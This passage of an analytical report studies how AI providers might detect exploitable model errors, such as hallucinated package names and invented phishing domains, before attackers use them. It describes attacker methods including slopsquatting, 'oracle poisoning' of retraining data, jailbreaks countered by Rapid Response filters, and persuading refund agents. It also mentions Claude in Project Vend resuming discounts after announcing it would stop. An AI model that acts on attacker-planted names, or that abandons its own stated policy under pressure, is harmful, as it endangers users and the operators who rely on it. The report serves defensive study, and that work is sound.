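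An attacker can also raise q(x), for example by publishing a tutorial that tells readers to paste a particular question into a chatbot when the answer usually contains a hallucinated package. A user-triggered error that was too rare to be worth exploiting would then become common among the tutorial's readers.

Experiments with artificial prompts suggest that p(x) does vary this much. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often five open-weight models would give a harmful answer to harmful questions instead of refusing. Another model then reworded each question 25 times, without trying to trick the five models. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1 in 5,000 to 45% with the most effective rewording.

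Those results concern refusals, so they may not apply to ordinary errors. The repetition test by Spracklen and colleagues is more direct evidence. Most hallucinated names recurred either on every rerun or on none, so an average recurrence rate across these prompts would not describe either group.

A log usually contains only one answer to each prompt, so a prompt that causes an error 1% of the time will look harmless in 99 of 100 logs. The provider could take suspicious prompts from its logs and run each one 300 times, which would give it a 95% chance of seeing such an error at least once. Doing this for every prompt would cost hundreds of times as much as answering the users did, so the provider would have to choose carefully which prompts to rerun.

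### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Rerunning prompts also makes it possible to estimate how bad the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, an Anthropic study, developed a method for this:

1. Take a random sample of prompts and estimate p(x) for each, either by running it many times or from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular answer.
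2. Keep the ten prompts with the highest p(x).
3. Convert each p(x) to a score, −ln(−ln p(x)), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that do at least as badly.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict events such as record floods from shorter histories. The line means that −ln p(x) for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold.

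Suppose the worst of 100 prompts causes an error 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 causes it 1% of the time. The value of −ln p(x) has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third, the forecast continues like this:

| Number of prompts | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1 million | 26% |
| 10 million | 40% |

If a provider tested only 1,000 prompts and none failed more than 1% of the time, it would have reason to expect some prompts to fail much more often after release.

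Jones and colleagues tested the method on artificial prompts that asked Claude models for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the score of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when predicting the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

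The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by no more than a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. These tests mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is often minuscule. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5 in a smaller test that ran each prompt at least 100 times and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer.

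That smaller test is closer to a search for hallucinated packages, which also looks for a name anywhere in the answer. From the forecast, the provider learns that one of the next million prompts will probably cause the error a quarter of the time, but it still has to find that prompt and the name.

The method also assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source. Prompts from recent logs fit this assumption fairly well for ordinary users, but not for attackers, who change their prompts after seeing what works. Jones and colleagues did not test that case. They also did not test forecasts for deployments more than 1,000 times larger than the sample. Going from a million logged prompts to a billion would stay within that ratio, but the line might bend somewhere beyond the range they checked.

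They suggest using the forecasts during deployment too. A provider could track the highest p(x) among live prompts and estimate how much longer the model can run before a serious failure becomes likely. Tracking it would also show whether the straight line still fits.

### Cheaper ways to measure rare failures

Later work mostly tries to estimate p(x) with less computation. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces the failure more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples.

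They also split 7,725 reworded questions into two groups and used the smaller group to forecast the worst cases in the larger one, with good results. The technique requires access to the model's weights, which providers have but attackers usually have only for open-weight models.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that an importance sampling estimate can collapse if the altered model produces only some forms of the failure, even though failures have become more frequent in the samples. For example, an altered model might keep inventing one package name but hardly ever produce another that the original model invents just as often.

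In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers at once without altering the model. They periodically shift computation to the unfinished answers that appear most likely to end in failure, based on the model's internal activity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which are too low for ordinary sampling to be practical. It also proposes a way to score such estimates that accounts for both missed failures and false alarms.

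These methods suit a provider that has already found an error and wants to know how likely a given prompt is to cause it. They need a clear definition of the error, so they won't reveal a kind of error that nobody has described.

A similar correction can make a log search more efficient. The analyst can oversample the conversations most likely to contain errors, such as those with failed commands, and give each a lower weight when estimating the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest doing this to find rarer failures in their simulations. The analyst still has to sample some ordinary-looking conversations, because otherwise the sample would miss errors that leave no failed command.

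### What more data doesn't fix

Some errors remain hidden however many conversations the analyst searches. If a grader catches only a fraction of an error's cases (its recall), the upper limit on the error's rate after an empty search of n conversations is 3/(recall × n). That is 3.3/n at 90% recall and 300/n at 1% recall, and at zero recall the search sets no limit. An insecure default that users, graders and tests all accept could appear in 10% of a billion conversations without being flagged. To find it, the provider needs a new kind of check, such as a security scanner that examines the code.

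Model updates are another problem. A new model has its own p(x) for every prompt, so a million clean conversations with the old model put no limit on the new one's errors. Error rates can also change while a single model is deployed. When Williams and colleagues compared misbehavior rates in ChatGPT logs over time, the rate for the typical category varied more within a deployment than between one model and the next. They caution that OpenAI had changed the models' instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. An analyst who combines several months of logs to find rarer errors may therefore be combining several different error rates.

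Rare errors also take time to accumulate. Suppose a hallucinated name appears in one of every 10 million conversations, and the provider samples 1% of 1.2 billion conversations a week. The sample would contain its first case after about six days on average. If a privacy threshold hid the name until 20 accounts in the sample had received it, the analyst would wait about 17 weeks to see it, and roughly 2,000 users would have seen it by then. If the provider replaced the model after three months, the analyst would probably never find the name.

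Searching all the traffic would shorten the wait to little more than a day, but review takes time too. In its study of GPT-5.4, OpenAI measured real error rates over the period from 7 to 21 days after release. That is reasonable for a study but slow compared with registering a package, which takes minutes.

More data also doesn't help with errors that only an attacker would trigger, because q(x) stays at zero until somebody sends the prompt. A new feature can immediately expose the model to new prompts of this kind. If an agent gains the power to issue refunds on Monday, the logs from before Monday contain no attempts to persuade it to issue one.

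## Do defenders find exploitable errors before attackers do?

Defenders have found some exploitable errors before attackers did, but in the public cases they found them by probing models or searching public code. No case has turned up in which an AI company found such an error first by mining its deployment logs. Most of the evidence on timing therefore comes from artificial prompts. The best precedent for using logs is in ordinary software, where Microsoft has searched crash reports for signs of attack.

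### What attackers and providers can see

An attacker can start probing a model as soon as it is public and needs only one error worth exploiting. The security company Socket argues that attackers don't need large prompt logs because a small number of answers reveals the names that models repeatedly hallucinate. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) reached a similar result by probing models for "skills", add-on instructions that people install in their agents. In one setup it tested, 25 names accounted for 63% of the hallucinated recommendations and 50 accounted for 96%.

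Attackers can also guess what users will ask for. Many people presumably ask for trending projects, so a public list of them is a rough substitute for a provider's logs. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) picked software projects from such a list and asked six models where to find them. The models named the wrong owner for 92% of the recent projects, and commercial coding assistants made the same kind of mistake. The team told the vendors before publishing. After registering a package, an attacker can watch its public download count.

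The provider has far more data than an attacker probing the model. Churilov collected about 40,000 answers from each model, and a service that answers a million coding questions a day would record that many in an hour. The difference matters most for rare names. If a name appears in one of every 10 million answers, the service would log it about once every ten days. Someone probing blindly would spend about $58,000 to see it once, at the average price per answer in Churilov's sweep, or $2,800 using only DeepSeek's model. But a name that reaches one user every ten days is rarely worth exploiting, so the errors that blind probing misses would mostly earn an attacker little.

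Logs give the provider a bigger advantage when an error depends on something that someone probing the model can't easily recreate, such as a long agent session or a company's private instructions to the model. They also help when each guess costs money. Publishing a package is free, so an attacker can try every promising name, but registering 250,000 web domains at, say, $10 each would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would have to choose which domains to register, and only the provider can see which ones the model has given its users.

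Providers can also learn about errors from users and from bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws:

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | How many users received an error, and often whether an agent acted on it | Errors that nobody has triggered, or that occurred in conversations the provider didn't keep |
| Probing | That a model repeats an error, possibly before any user has met it | How many users meet the error, or whether they act on it |
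| Bug bounties | That an outsider can reproduce an error and perhaps exploit it | How common the error is, or what lies outside the bounty's rules |
| User reports | Harm or odd behavior that somebody noticed | Errors that users accepted as correct |

Outside bounty hunters have to probe a model to find its errors, so a bounty mainly adds more people and ideas to the search. A bounty may not help against slopsquatting if the company treats an invented package name as an ordinary wrong answer and declines to pay for it.

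### Unit 42's list of invented domains

The most detailed public attempt to get ahead of attackers is the June 2026 study by Unit 42. It used probing and no provider's logs. The researchers built a system that works as follows:

1. A program researches a brand's products and portals, then writes varied prompts about them. It produced 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, many of which exploited known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept that whatever the question mentions exists.
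2. Two models answer the prompts at three levels of randomness. Their answers contained 2.1 million different web addresses.
3. The system checks the addresses against threat records, page content and ownership data.
4. It adds unregistered domains to a watchlist, which reached about 250,000 names.
5. When somebody registers a listed domain, the system examines the new owner and site, then drops the domain or marks it malicious.

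Unit 42 considers a name especially valuable to attackers if it appears even at the least random setting or if both models produce it. The models invented addresses most often at the most random setting, where 43.1% of addresses led nowhere, compared with 34.6% at the least random setting and 32.5% in between.

When Unit 42 checked the addresses, it found that 13,229 of them (0.61%) were already listed as malicious in threat records, and two thirds of those distributed malware. There is no evidence that the owners chose these addresses because models produce them.

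The study describes six cases from the domains it watched:

| Imitated organisation | From first invention to registration | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | A site that stole payment details |
| A national postal service | 51 days | A malicious Android app |
| A sports betting company | 45 days | A site that stole login details |
| A rival betting company | 40 days | A site of the same design, by the same actor |
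| A regional European bank | 35 days | A new registration of the domain, with no attack described |
| A bank in the United Arab Emirates | Minus 11 months | A site that stole login details from database administrators |

On March 8, 2026, the models in the marketplace case produced 13 addresses on the same unregistered domain. Somebody registered it on March 31, and Unit 42 noticed the same day. The site collected card details and identity documents, and let its operator capture one-time passwords. Files on its server showed that the attacker had built the site with an AI coding assistant.

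Lead time is the time between a defender's discovery of an exploitable error and an attacker's first use of it. Unit 42's interval is close to this measure. It ends when the domain is registered, but the fake sites went live within hours of registration, so the difference is small. The study reports lead times of 18 to 51 days, but none of the six cases has a lead time of 18 days. The missing case may be a benefits-portal domain that appears only in the list of technical indicators at the end.

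### What the lead times show

The study shows that probing can produce a domain name weeks before a criminal registers it. It is much weaker evidence that criminals get such names from models, or that defenders usually have 18 to 51 days.

The length of the lead depends heavily on when the defender looked. One actor registered both betting domains within 18 minutes, but the lead was five days longer for one because the models had produced that name earlier. If Unit 42 had run the same prompts a year earlier, it might have reported leads of more than a year. The 23-day lead also didn't prevent the marketplace attack, because the domain stayed on sale throughout.

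Five successes are few for a list of 250,000 names. Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of malicious registrations or say how many listed domains went to harmless owners. Phishers also registered convincing names long before chatbots existed. SiliconANGLE's *Report finds cybersquatting is on the rise and targeting major brands* (2020) describes an earlier Unit 42 study that found 13,857 lookalike domains registered in one December, of which 2,595 were malicious. At that rate, criminals would have registered about 11,000 malicious lookalikes between February 18, 2026, the earliest invention date Unit 42 gives, and the newer study's publication on June 30. If one in 2,000 of them matched the watchlist by coincidence, Unit 42 would have had five or six cases. This is a rough check, because the older figure covers different brands and a different period.

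The study has no comparison group. Unit 42 could have made a second list of 250,000 plausible names that neither model had produced, perhaps by joining each brand to words such as "login" or "business", and watched both lists for the same months. Five malicious registrations on the models' list and none on the other would be only fairly strong evidence that the models' names were more attractive to criminals. If the two lists were equally attractive, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of all five falling on the models' list, or 1 in 16 if the two betting domains count as one event.

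Churilov comes closest to such a comparison, for package names. He had accidentally left part of his list of hallucinated names public for six months, so he could compare published names with unpublished ones. People registered about 1% of each group. The 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, which rules out a rush by attackers to use the list, but publication could still have tripled the rate. The comparison also can't show whether hallucinated names attract more registrations than other plausible names, because models had produced all the names in both groups.

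In the UAE bank case, the attacker registered the domain on April 1, 2025, two months before one of the two models was released and in the same month as the other. This contradicts the Unit 42 study's statement that both models were released before anyone registered the malicious domains. It also suggests that a criminal could think of the bank's name plus "business" without help, though Unit 42 reads the case as confirmation that models and criminals arrive at the same names. Defenders were clearly too late in this case, since the phishing campaign had run for almost a year before the models produced the name.

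The attacker's use of a coding assistant in the marketplace case also does little to support Unit 42's claim that the attacker, like the researchers, found the domain through a model's prediction. Unit 42's description of the assistant's session records covers copying shop pages and writing the site's software, but doesn't mention the assistant suggesting a domain. Many criminals now use such tools to write code, regardless of how they choose their domain names.

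There is also no evidence that any victim arrived through a model. The three marketplace prompts that Unit 42 prints are requests for a payment test system, an administrator's dashboard and a billing portal. Shoppers, whom the site was built to rob, would be unlikely to ask for the first two. Both models were also small, cheap versions from 2025, so the results may not apply to a current chatbot that looks up addresses on the web. A provider could investigate whether its model led victims to the site by searching its logs for the domain and counting the users who received it after March 31.

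OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, nevertheless classifies the study as a case of realised harm in which hallucinations contributed to the theft of login details. The phishing sites were real, but the evidence does not establish that they were linked to hallucinations.

Palo Alto Networks sells products that block malicious domains, and the article advertises several of them. This commercial interest is a reason to want a comparison group before accepting the claim that attackers are "actively weaponizing" hallucinated domains. It doesn't make the dates wrong, and the company deserves some credit for publishing the case in which it was 11 months late.

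### How Microsoft sorts a billion computers' crashes

Software companies have faced a similar search problem for decades. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes Windows Error Reporting, which asks a user's permission to send Microsoft a report when a program crashes. By then it covered about a billion computers. Like deployment logs, these reports come from real use, but they record failures rather than everything a program did.

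The system groups reports into "buckets", each of which ideally contains all the crashes from one bug and no others. The user's computer first makes a label from the program's name and version, the component that failed, and the exact position in that component's code. Microsoft's servers then apply about 500 rules to split or merge buckets. In over 90% of cases, the computer sends only the label, because Microsoft already has enough detail about that bug. For a new or puzzling crash, the servers request part of the computer's memory.

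A hallucinated package name could serve as a similar label for grouping model errors, although even crashes can be hard to sort. Glerum and colleagues estimate that up to 37% of PowerPoint reports may have gone into the wrong bucket, mostly because reports of the same bug were split across several buckets.

Crash reports revealed bugs that other methods had missed. Before Windows Vista came out, programmers used code analysis tools to fix more than 100,000 problems, and crash reports from test users then led them to another 5,000. Some bugs in older products had survived for over five years because they occurred too rarely to reproduce in a laboratory. Microsoft's programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug reported automatically as one reported by a person. Glerum and colleagues explain that people describe symptoms, whereas the automatic report records what was happening inside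 the program.

Sorting crashes by frequency makes sense when most come from ordinary bugs, but it works badly for security. Microsoft's *Another interesting detail from the analysis of Windows Error Reporting data* (2008) reports that a virus and its variants caused the six largest groups of crashes in Windows Explorer, the program for browsing files. The smallest of those groups was 80 times the size of the largest one caused by a bug. Microsoft (2009) described a tool that instead rates a crash by how likely it is to be exploitable. The tool is designed to err towards false alarms, and it doesn't try to work out how an attacker would deliver the attack.

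### The crash report that exposed MS08-067

John Lambert, who worked on security at Microsoft, told the podcast Darknet Diaries how crash reports became a way to find attacks. In 2007 a customer reported a break-in through an unknown flaw in the Windows software that looks up internet addresses. Lambert's colleagues went back through the crash reports and found that Microsoft had received evidence of the same attack before the customer's call but hadn't known to look for it. The address-lookup software hardly ever crashed, so the few reports about it had come from attackers' failed attempts.

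Lambert then studied how attacks fail. An attack written for English-language Windows may crash the Chinese version. He used such patterns to narrow down more than a billion reports a month, and on September 25, 2008 he opened one that resembled millions of crashes from an old flaw. But the computer already had the fix for that flaw, and the report contained attack code that used an unfamiliar technique. Lambert couldn't find the faulty code himself, but a colleague who half expected a false alarm found it after a couple of days.

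The flaw let an attacker take over a Windows computer without a password and without the user doing anything, which meant that a worm, a program that spreads by itself, could use it. The fix became known as MS08-067, after the number of its security bulletin. Mador, Childs and Misner, in *MS08-067*, give most of the dates in this timeline:

| Date in 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 17 | The first known attacks begin |
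| September 25 | Lambert opens the crash report |
| October 6 | Microsoft starts its emergency response |
| October 23 | Microsoft releases the fix |
| November 21 | The first worm, Conficker.A, appears |
| December 29 | A more resilient version, Conficker.B, becomes widespread |

The attackers were therefore ahead by 39 days, even using the defenders' earliest date, so the defenders failed on lead time. Microsoft (2008) confirmed "limited, targeted attacks" in its bulletin, and *More detail about MS08-067, the out-of-band netapi32.dll security update* (Microsoft, 2008) says that these attacks had compromised fully updated computers.

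The crash report came 57 days before the first worm. The original attackers disappeared from the crash reports as soon as Microsoft released the fix, and Microsoft updated about 400 million computers in the week after the release. Conficker still infected millions of computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix. Finding the flaw after the first attackers did still helped a great deal, because most potential victims were unharmed. Finding a hallucinated package soon after an attacker registers it could help for the same reason.

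The accounts differ slightly on who deserves credit. Mador and colleagues write in their timeline that Microsoft began its emergency response after "customer reports". In an interview with the security company LevelBlue, Mador says that Lambert's team raised the alarm and had developed a method for using crash reports to find unknown flaws. Crash reports come from customers' computers, so both accounts may describe the same thing.

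Microsoft could see this attack only because the attacker's code sometimes failed. Lambert didn't know whether there were a hundred successful break-ins for each crash or a thousand. Failed attempts could also reveal an error that an attacker triggers in a language model, for example if someone tries many arguments on a customer-service agent before one wins a refund.

Slopsquatting leaves traces earlier, because users' commands to install a package the model invented fail until an attacker registers its name. A provider's logs could therefore contain weeks of warnings before any attack. The crash reports for MS08-067 couldn't have given such early warning.

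Crash reports can also help attackers. Dark Reading's *How Windows 'Crash Dumps' Aid Defenders* mentions news reports that the US National Security Agency used crash reports to get feedback on its attempts to break into computers. A provider's list of recurring model errors, ranked by how many users encounter each one, would save an attacker most of the work of probing the model, so the provider would have to guard the list as carefully as the logs.

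### Has log mining at an AI company ever come first?

Anthropic's search of its testing and training records is the closest public example, but it uncovered break-ins months after they happened and was not meant to find exploitable errors in customers' conversations. OpenAI's search for worsening sentiment used real ChatGPT conversations, but none of its published examples gives both the date an error was discovered and the date of the first attack.

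The lack of published successes is only weak evidence that log mining doesn't work, since a provider may keep its successes private while other models still make the same errors. The provider could publish the dates with little risk once nobody can register the names involved. For each error, outsiders would need to know when the provider found it, how many users had received it by then, and when somebody first tried to exploit it, if anyone did. The provider should also include errors that attackers reached first, or its successes would look more common than they are.

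The clearest cases so far of defenders finding an exploitable error before attackers come from two individual researchers. Lanyado claimed the package name "huggingface-cli", and Eriksen claimed "react-codeshift" after it had been public for about three months. Anyone who noticed "react-codeshift" in that time could have registered it and received the same install attempts from agents.

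## What should happen once an exploitable error is found?

Registering a hallucinated package name, as Lanyado and Eriksen did, can keep attackers from claiming it. A provider that finds such a name in its logs can also ask the registry to block it, check answers before anyone acts on them, retrain the model, and warn the people who received the name. The name should be registered or blocked before any warning goes out, because attackers could learn from the warning which package to register. The evidence on these repairs comes from artificial prompts and from what happened to one researcher's list of names, not from deployment logs.

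### Blocking or reserving the name

Blocking a package name at the registry protects everyone, including agents that follow old copied instructions and users of other models. PyPI can add a name to its prohibited list. npm can put a name under a "security hold", which leaves a harmless placeholder in the registry. Aikido Security reports that npm has done this with "unused-imports", though only after someone had published malware under that name.

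Prohibiting a package name is better for log mining than reserving it with a placeholder. Commands to install a prohibited name keep failing, so the provider can still count them. A placeholder installs without an error, which hides the model's mistake and makes the name look valid to any program that only checks whether it exists.

Blocking package names can get in the way of real projects. In a forum discussion of *PEP 752*, a proposal for reserved namespaces in Python registries, a maintainer describes a name that PyPI reports as missing, apparently because somebody has reserved it without publishing anything. The maintainers couldn't find out who had reserved it. A registry could reduce such problems by giving a reason for each block and a way to appeal.

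If a researcher or company registers the made-up package name as a placeholder, anyone who breaks into their account can replace it with malware. The owner of the package whose name the model got wrong is probably the best one to hold the placeholder, and can also use it to direct people to the right package.

### Checking names before anyone installs them

A provider can also stop its model from writing the name of a package that doesn't exist. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this while the model is writing. A model produces text in tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. After "pip install", PackMonitor rules out every token that can't lead to a name on PyPI's list, and it lets the model end the name only when the name is complete.

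Five small open-weight models then produced no made-up package names in install commands when tested on artificial prompts. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, and scores on a coding test didn't change. The test covered only "pip install" commands in chat, so it doesn't show that the method works for requirements files or agents.

A name on the list can still be the wrong one, as with "faiss". PackMonitor may even steer a model towards such a name, because once the model has written "google-", it must finish with a listed name that begins that way, whoever published it. In *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, Schipper (2026) gives the example of "tabula", which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files although it is a text formatter last updated in 2012.

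Attackers can also get names onto the list. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that nearly 800 malicious npm packages appeared within 48 hours in August 2026. A provider that copied the registry's list every day could have approved many of them. Accepting only packages older than, say, 90 days would keep out most new malware, but it would also reject legitimate new packages. Turning off installation scripts wouldn't have stopped this malware, because it ran when a program imported the package.

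For agents, the check can run outside the model. Tencent has proposed a program that intercepts an agent's install commands, as 張 reports in *幽靈依賴* (2026). Such a program could look at a package's age and owner, then ask a person about anything doubtful. It would have to ask rarely, or people would approve everything without reading it.

### Retraining the model

Retraining corrects the model itself, so nobody has to check each answer, but it can damage the model's other abilities. The 2024 study of hallucinated packages tried ordinary retraining on answers that contained only real packages. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tested a narrower method called adaptive unlearning:

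1. The model answers coding prompts that have made it hallucinate package names.
2. A program looks up every name in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
3. Training makes the existing names more likely and the missing ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before.
4. When a prompt stops producing missing names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process continues.

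For a missing name, let p_old be the probability that the original model writes it and p_new the probability after training. Training tries to reduce this quantity, the loss:

loss = −ln σ(−β ln(p_new/p_old)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The setting β controls how strongly training suppresses the name. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 when the two probabilities are equal and 0.01 when the name is a hundred times less likely, so training does little to suppress the name further once it is rare. Older methods that keep suppressing it can ruin the rest of the model.

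| Model | Method | Hallucinated share of names | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Ordinary retraining | 16.1% → 2.7% | 72.6% → 45.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | Ordinary retraining | 26.3% → 10.3% | 18.3% → 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Adaptive unlearning | 21.2% → 2.6% | 67.0% → 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 16B | Adaptive unlearning | 27.8% → 6.1% | 77.4% → 73.2% |

The table shows that retraining doesn't have to lower a model's coding score by a third. It can't show exactly how much better the newer method is, because the two studies used different prompts and coding tests.

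The test of adaptive unlearning was fairly easy, though. The team trained each model on 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many hallucinations, and tested it on 40 rewordings of the same 20 tasks. This shows that the repair still works when the prompts are reworded, but not that the model would stop inventing packages for other tasks. A provider could test the model on other tasks using coding questions from its logs.

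The method also treats every name on PyPI as correct. In one example, training made the model almost certain to recommend "wsgiref". That module comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it, but the program counted the recommendation as a success because the name is on PyPI.

An attacker can exploit this weakness by registering a hallucinated name before the retraining starts. The lookup then finds the name, and the training makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package. Spracklen and colleagues call this "oracle poisoning" and warn that nothing in the process would reveal it. The attack is plausible because somebody registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 hallucinated names within about six months. A provider that used the registry's current list would train its model to prefer all 25, including the one that carried malware.

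Spracklen and colleagues recommend using a saved copy of the package registry that somebody has checked for packages attackers registered under names that models invented. Deployment logs could help with this check because they show when the model first produced each name, and any package created under that name after that date deserves inspection. This would miss a package that an attacker registered before then because another company's model had already invented the same name.

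A retrained model may also replace an old invention with a new one, so the provider should probe it again before release. Retraining doesn't protect people who run an older copy of an open-weight model on their own machines.

### Warning the people who received the name

If nobody has registered the package name the model suggested, the provider can wait for the registry to block it before telling anyone else. If a malicious package is already available under that name, the provider should warn the affected accounts at once, since the attacker knows the name anyway. A useful warning would include when the model suggested the package, how to remove it, and which passwords and keys to replace.

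The provider can't identify affected customers whose conversations it hasn't kept. Those customers have to search their own records, so the provider must tell them the package's name. Some warnings will also reach people who never installed the package, and if the provider sends many of these, customers will stop reading them.

### Errors that an attacker triggers

When an attacker causes the error with a particular kind of message, the provider can train a filter to recognise similar messages. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give forbidden information. They started with one successful example of each of several attack types, had a language model write about 1,000 variations of each, and trained a filter on these variations and harmless prompts.

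Attacks of the same types then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and new variants of them less than 1/15 as often. The filtered models refused harmless requests from WildChat slightly more often. The attacks were artificial and the models dated from 2024. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the defender could recognise a successful attack afterwards, which is more plausible when the attacker asks for bomb instructions than when the attacker obtains a refund that looks like any other.

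The nearest current equivalents are Anthropic's real-time classifiers and OpenAI's monitor for agents, but it's unclear from the companies' descriptions how quickly they add newly discovered tricks to these filters.

A filter is also a poor way to protect a customer-service agent that gives in to polite arguments, because honest customers make similar arguments. It would be safer to limit what the agent can do, for example by having the payment software reject any refund outside the company's policy, however persuasive the customer is. In Project Vend, Claude resumed offering discounts within days of announcing that it would stop, whereas a rule in the checkout software would have kept blocking them.

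### Why one company's repair isn't enough

Suppose five services receive the same number of coding questions and all generate the same nonexistent package name equally often. If one company corrects its model, an attacker who registers the name can still reach four fifths of the original victims. The registry can protect all of them by blocking the name, so whoever finds a shared name should normally report it to the registry first.

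On April 29, 2026, for example, Churilov sent PyPI Security and Socket his list, then 127 long, of package names that all five models had invented. PyPI Security replied that the registry's list of prohibited names and its rules treating similar spellings as the same name prevented outsiders from registering all but 41 of the 109 PyPI names.

Socket reviewed the 18 npm names and ruled out six. Four belonged to Ember's namespace, one was a real package, and one was already an npm placeholder. Socket passed the other 12 to its threat intelligence team. That left 53 names open to attackers, a count made before Churilov corrected the list.

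One researcher couldn't report risky package names to npm by email because its security address no longer accepted outside messages. The support site sent him to a bug bounty that requires researchers to have an established reputation there, which he considered unsuitable for an academic report. Registries need a simpler way to receive reports covering thousands of risky names.

PyPI has worked on an interface that lets software report malware, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A package name that no one has registered isn't malware yet, so a provider would need a similar channel for reporting names that might become dangerous.

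Churilov also planned to tell each AI company its own model's error rate. A company may see from the rate that it has a problem, but it needs the names to correct the errors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, could pass names between its members. It would have to include other developers to reach every company whose model makes the same error, since one of the five models came from DeepSeek.

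Government agencies could help with errors that no package registry can block, such as a placeholder key that thousands of websites use, but they may be slow. NIST, the US agency that adds details to public vulnerability records, admitted in April 2026 that it couldn't keep up, according to 張. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. For package names, it makes more sense to let registries act directly and have government set minimum duties for reporting and response.

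### Does publishing the names help attackers?

On April 30, the day after his disclosure, Churilov accidentally put the whole list in a public code repository. He noticed on July 23 and told Socket. In August he removed the list from the current files, but it stayed in the repository's history and in an open archive until November 7. People downloaded the archive 20 times, and someone else's copy of the repository still contains the list.

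Churilov used the accident as a natural experiment, a comparison that events set up rather than the researcher. He checked how many names outsiders had registered by November:

| Group | Names compared | Registered |
|---|---|---|
| On the public list | 87 | 0 |
| Not on the public list | 101 | 2 |

Together, that is about 1%, the same share as in his full set of 2,282. If publication made no difference, each group would average about one registration, so counts of zero and two are not surprising.

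The comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Churilov calculates that it could have detected a rise in the registration rate only if the rate reached about 10.5%, roughly ten times the normal rate. None of the 87 names was registered, which by the rule of three is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3.4%, about three times the overall rate.

Attackers may also never have seen the file, since a little-known repository is less visible than a popular website. But the public names were the ones that all five models invented, which should have made them more attractive to attackers. The result is mildly reassuring about obscure leaks, but it doesn't show that a provider could safely advertise such a list.

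Keeping bare names secret also gives little protection, because anyone can collect many of them for about $1,160. So a provider shouldn't delay telling a registry, an affected customer or another AI company just because the recipient might leak a name. It should still avoid posting open names publicly, because doing so would save attackers some work and help defenders little.

### Why the findings are themselves a target

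Package registries can also log failed requests to install packages that don't exist. A registry could count these requests to see which missing names are most in demand across all models, without reading any conversations. An attacker with the same log would know which names to register and roughly how many installations to expect.

The log would also contain private package names that misconfigured company systems request by mistake. In 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan used such names to get code running inside more than 35 companies. He had to gather them from leaked files and error messages, but a log of failed installs would already have listed them.

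Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation told The Register that, without more transparency, it is "difficult, and likely impossible" to count the attempted installs that hallucinations cause (*LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything*, 2025). A package registry receives install requests but has no access to the conversations that led to them. A model provider could send the registry a list of package names its model has made up and get back only the number of failed installs for each, so neither would have to share its logs.

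Spies have already taken an interest in records that companies collect to fix errors. *NSA Collects MS Windows Error Information* (Schneier, 2017) quotes a 2013 Der Spiegel report that said the US National Security Agency's hacking unit could enter a target computer's identifiers into a database and be notified when that computer crashed. An internal presentation suggested that the agency picked the crash reports out of internet traffic. The reports could reveal problems on the computer, including security flaws that the agency might use to break in.

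At first the NSA only read the crash reports a computer sent, and Der Spiegel thought the method had little practical importance. TIME's *The TAO of the NSA* overstates this when it describes the agency as breaking into computers by searching crash reports. Schneier raises the more worrying possibility that someone could use the whole collection of reports to find unknown flaws. A former Microsoft employee replied that the data are very helpful for this, and that Microsoft has encrypted the reports in transit since Windows 8 or 10. The discovery of MS08-067 supports the claim that the data are helpful, since the same reports could have led an attacker to that flaw.

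A provider's findings would be easier to exploit than raw crash reports because the provider has already sorted them. The details that most need protection are those attackers can't get by probing the model: how many users received each invented name, which customers' agents ran the command, and which names an unreleased model will invent.

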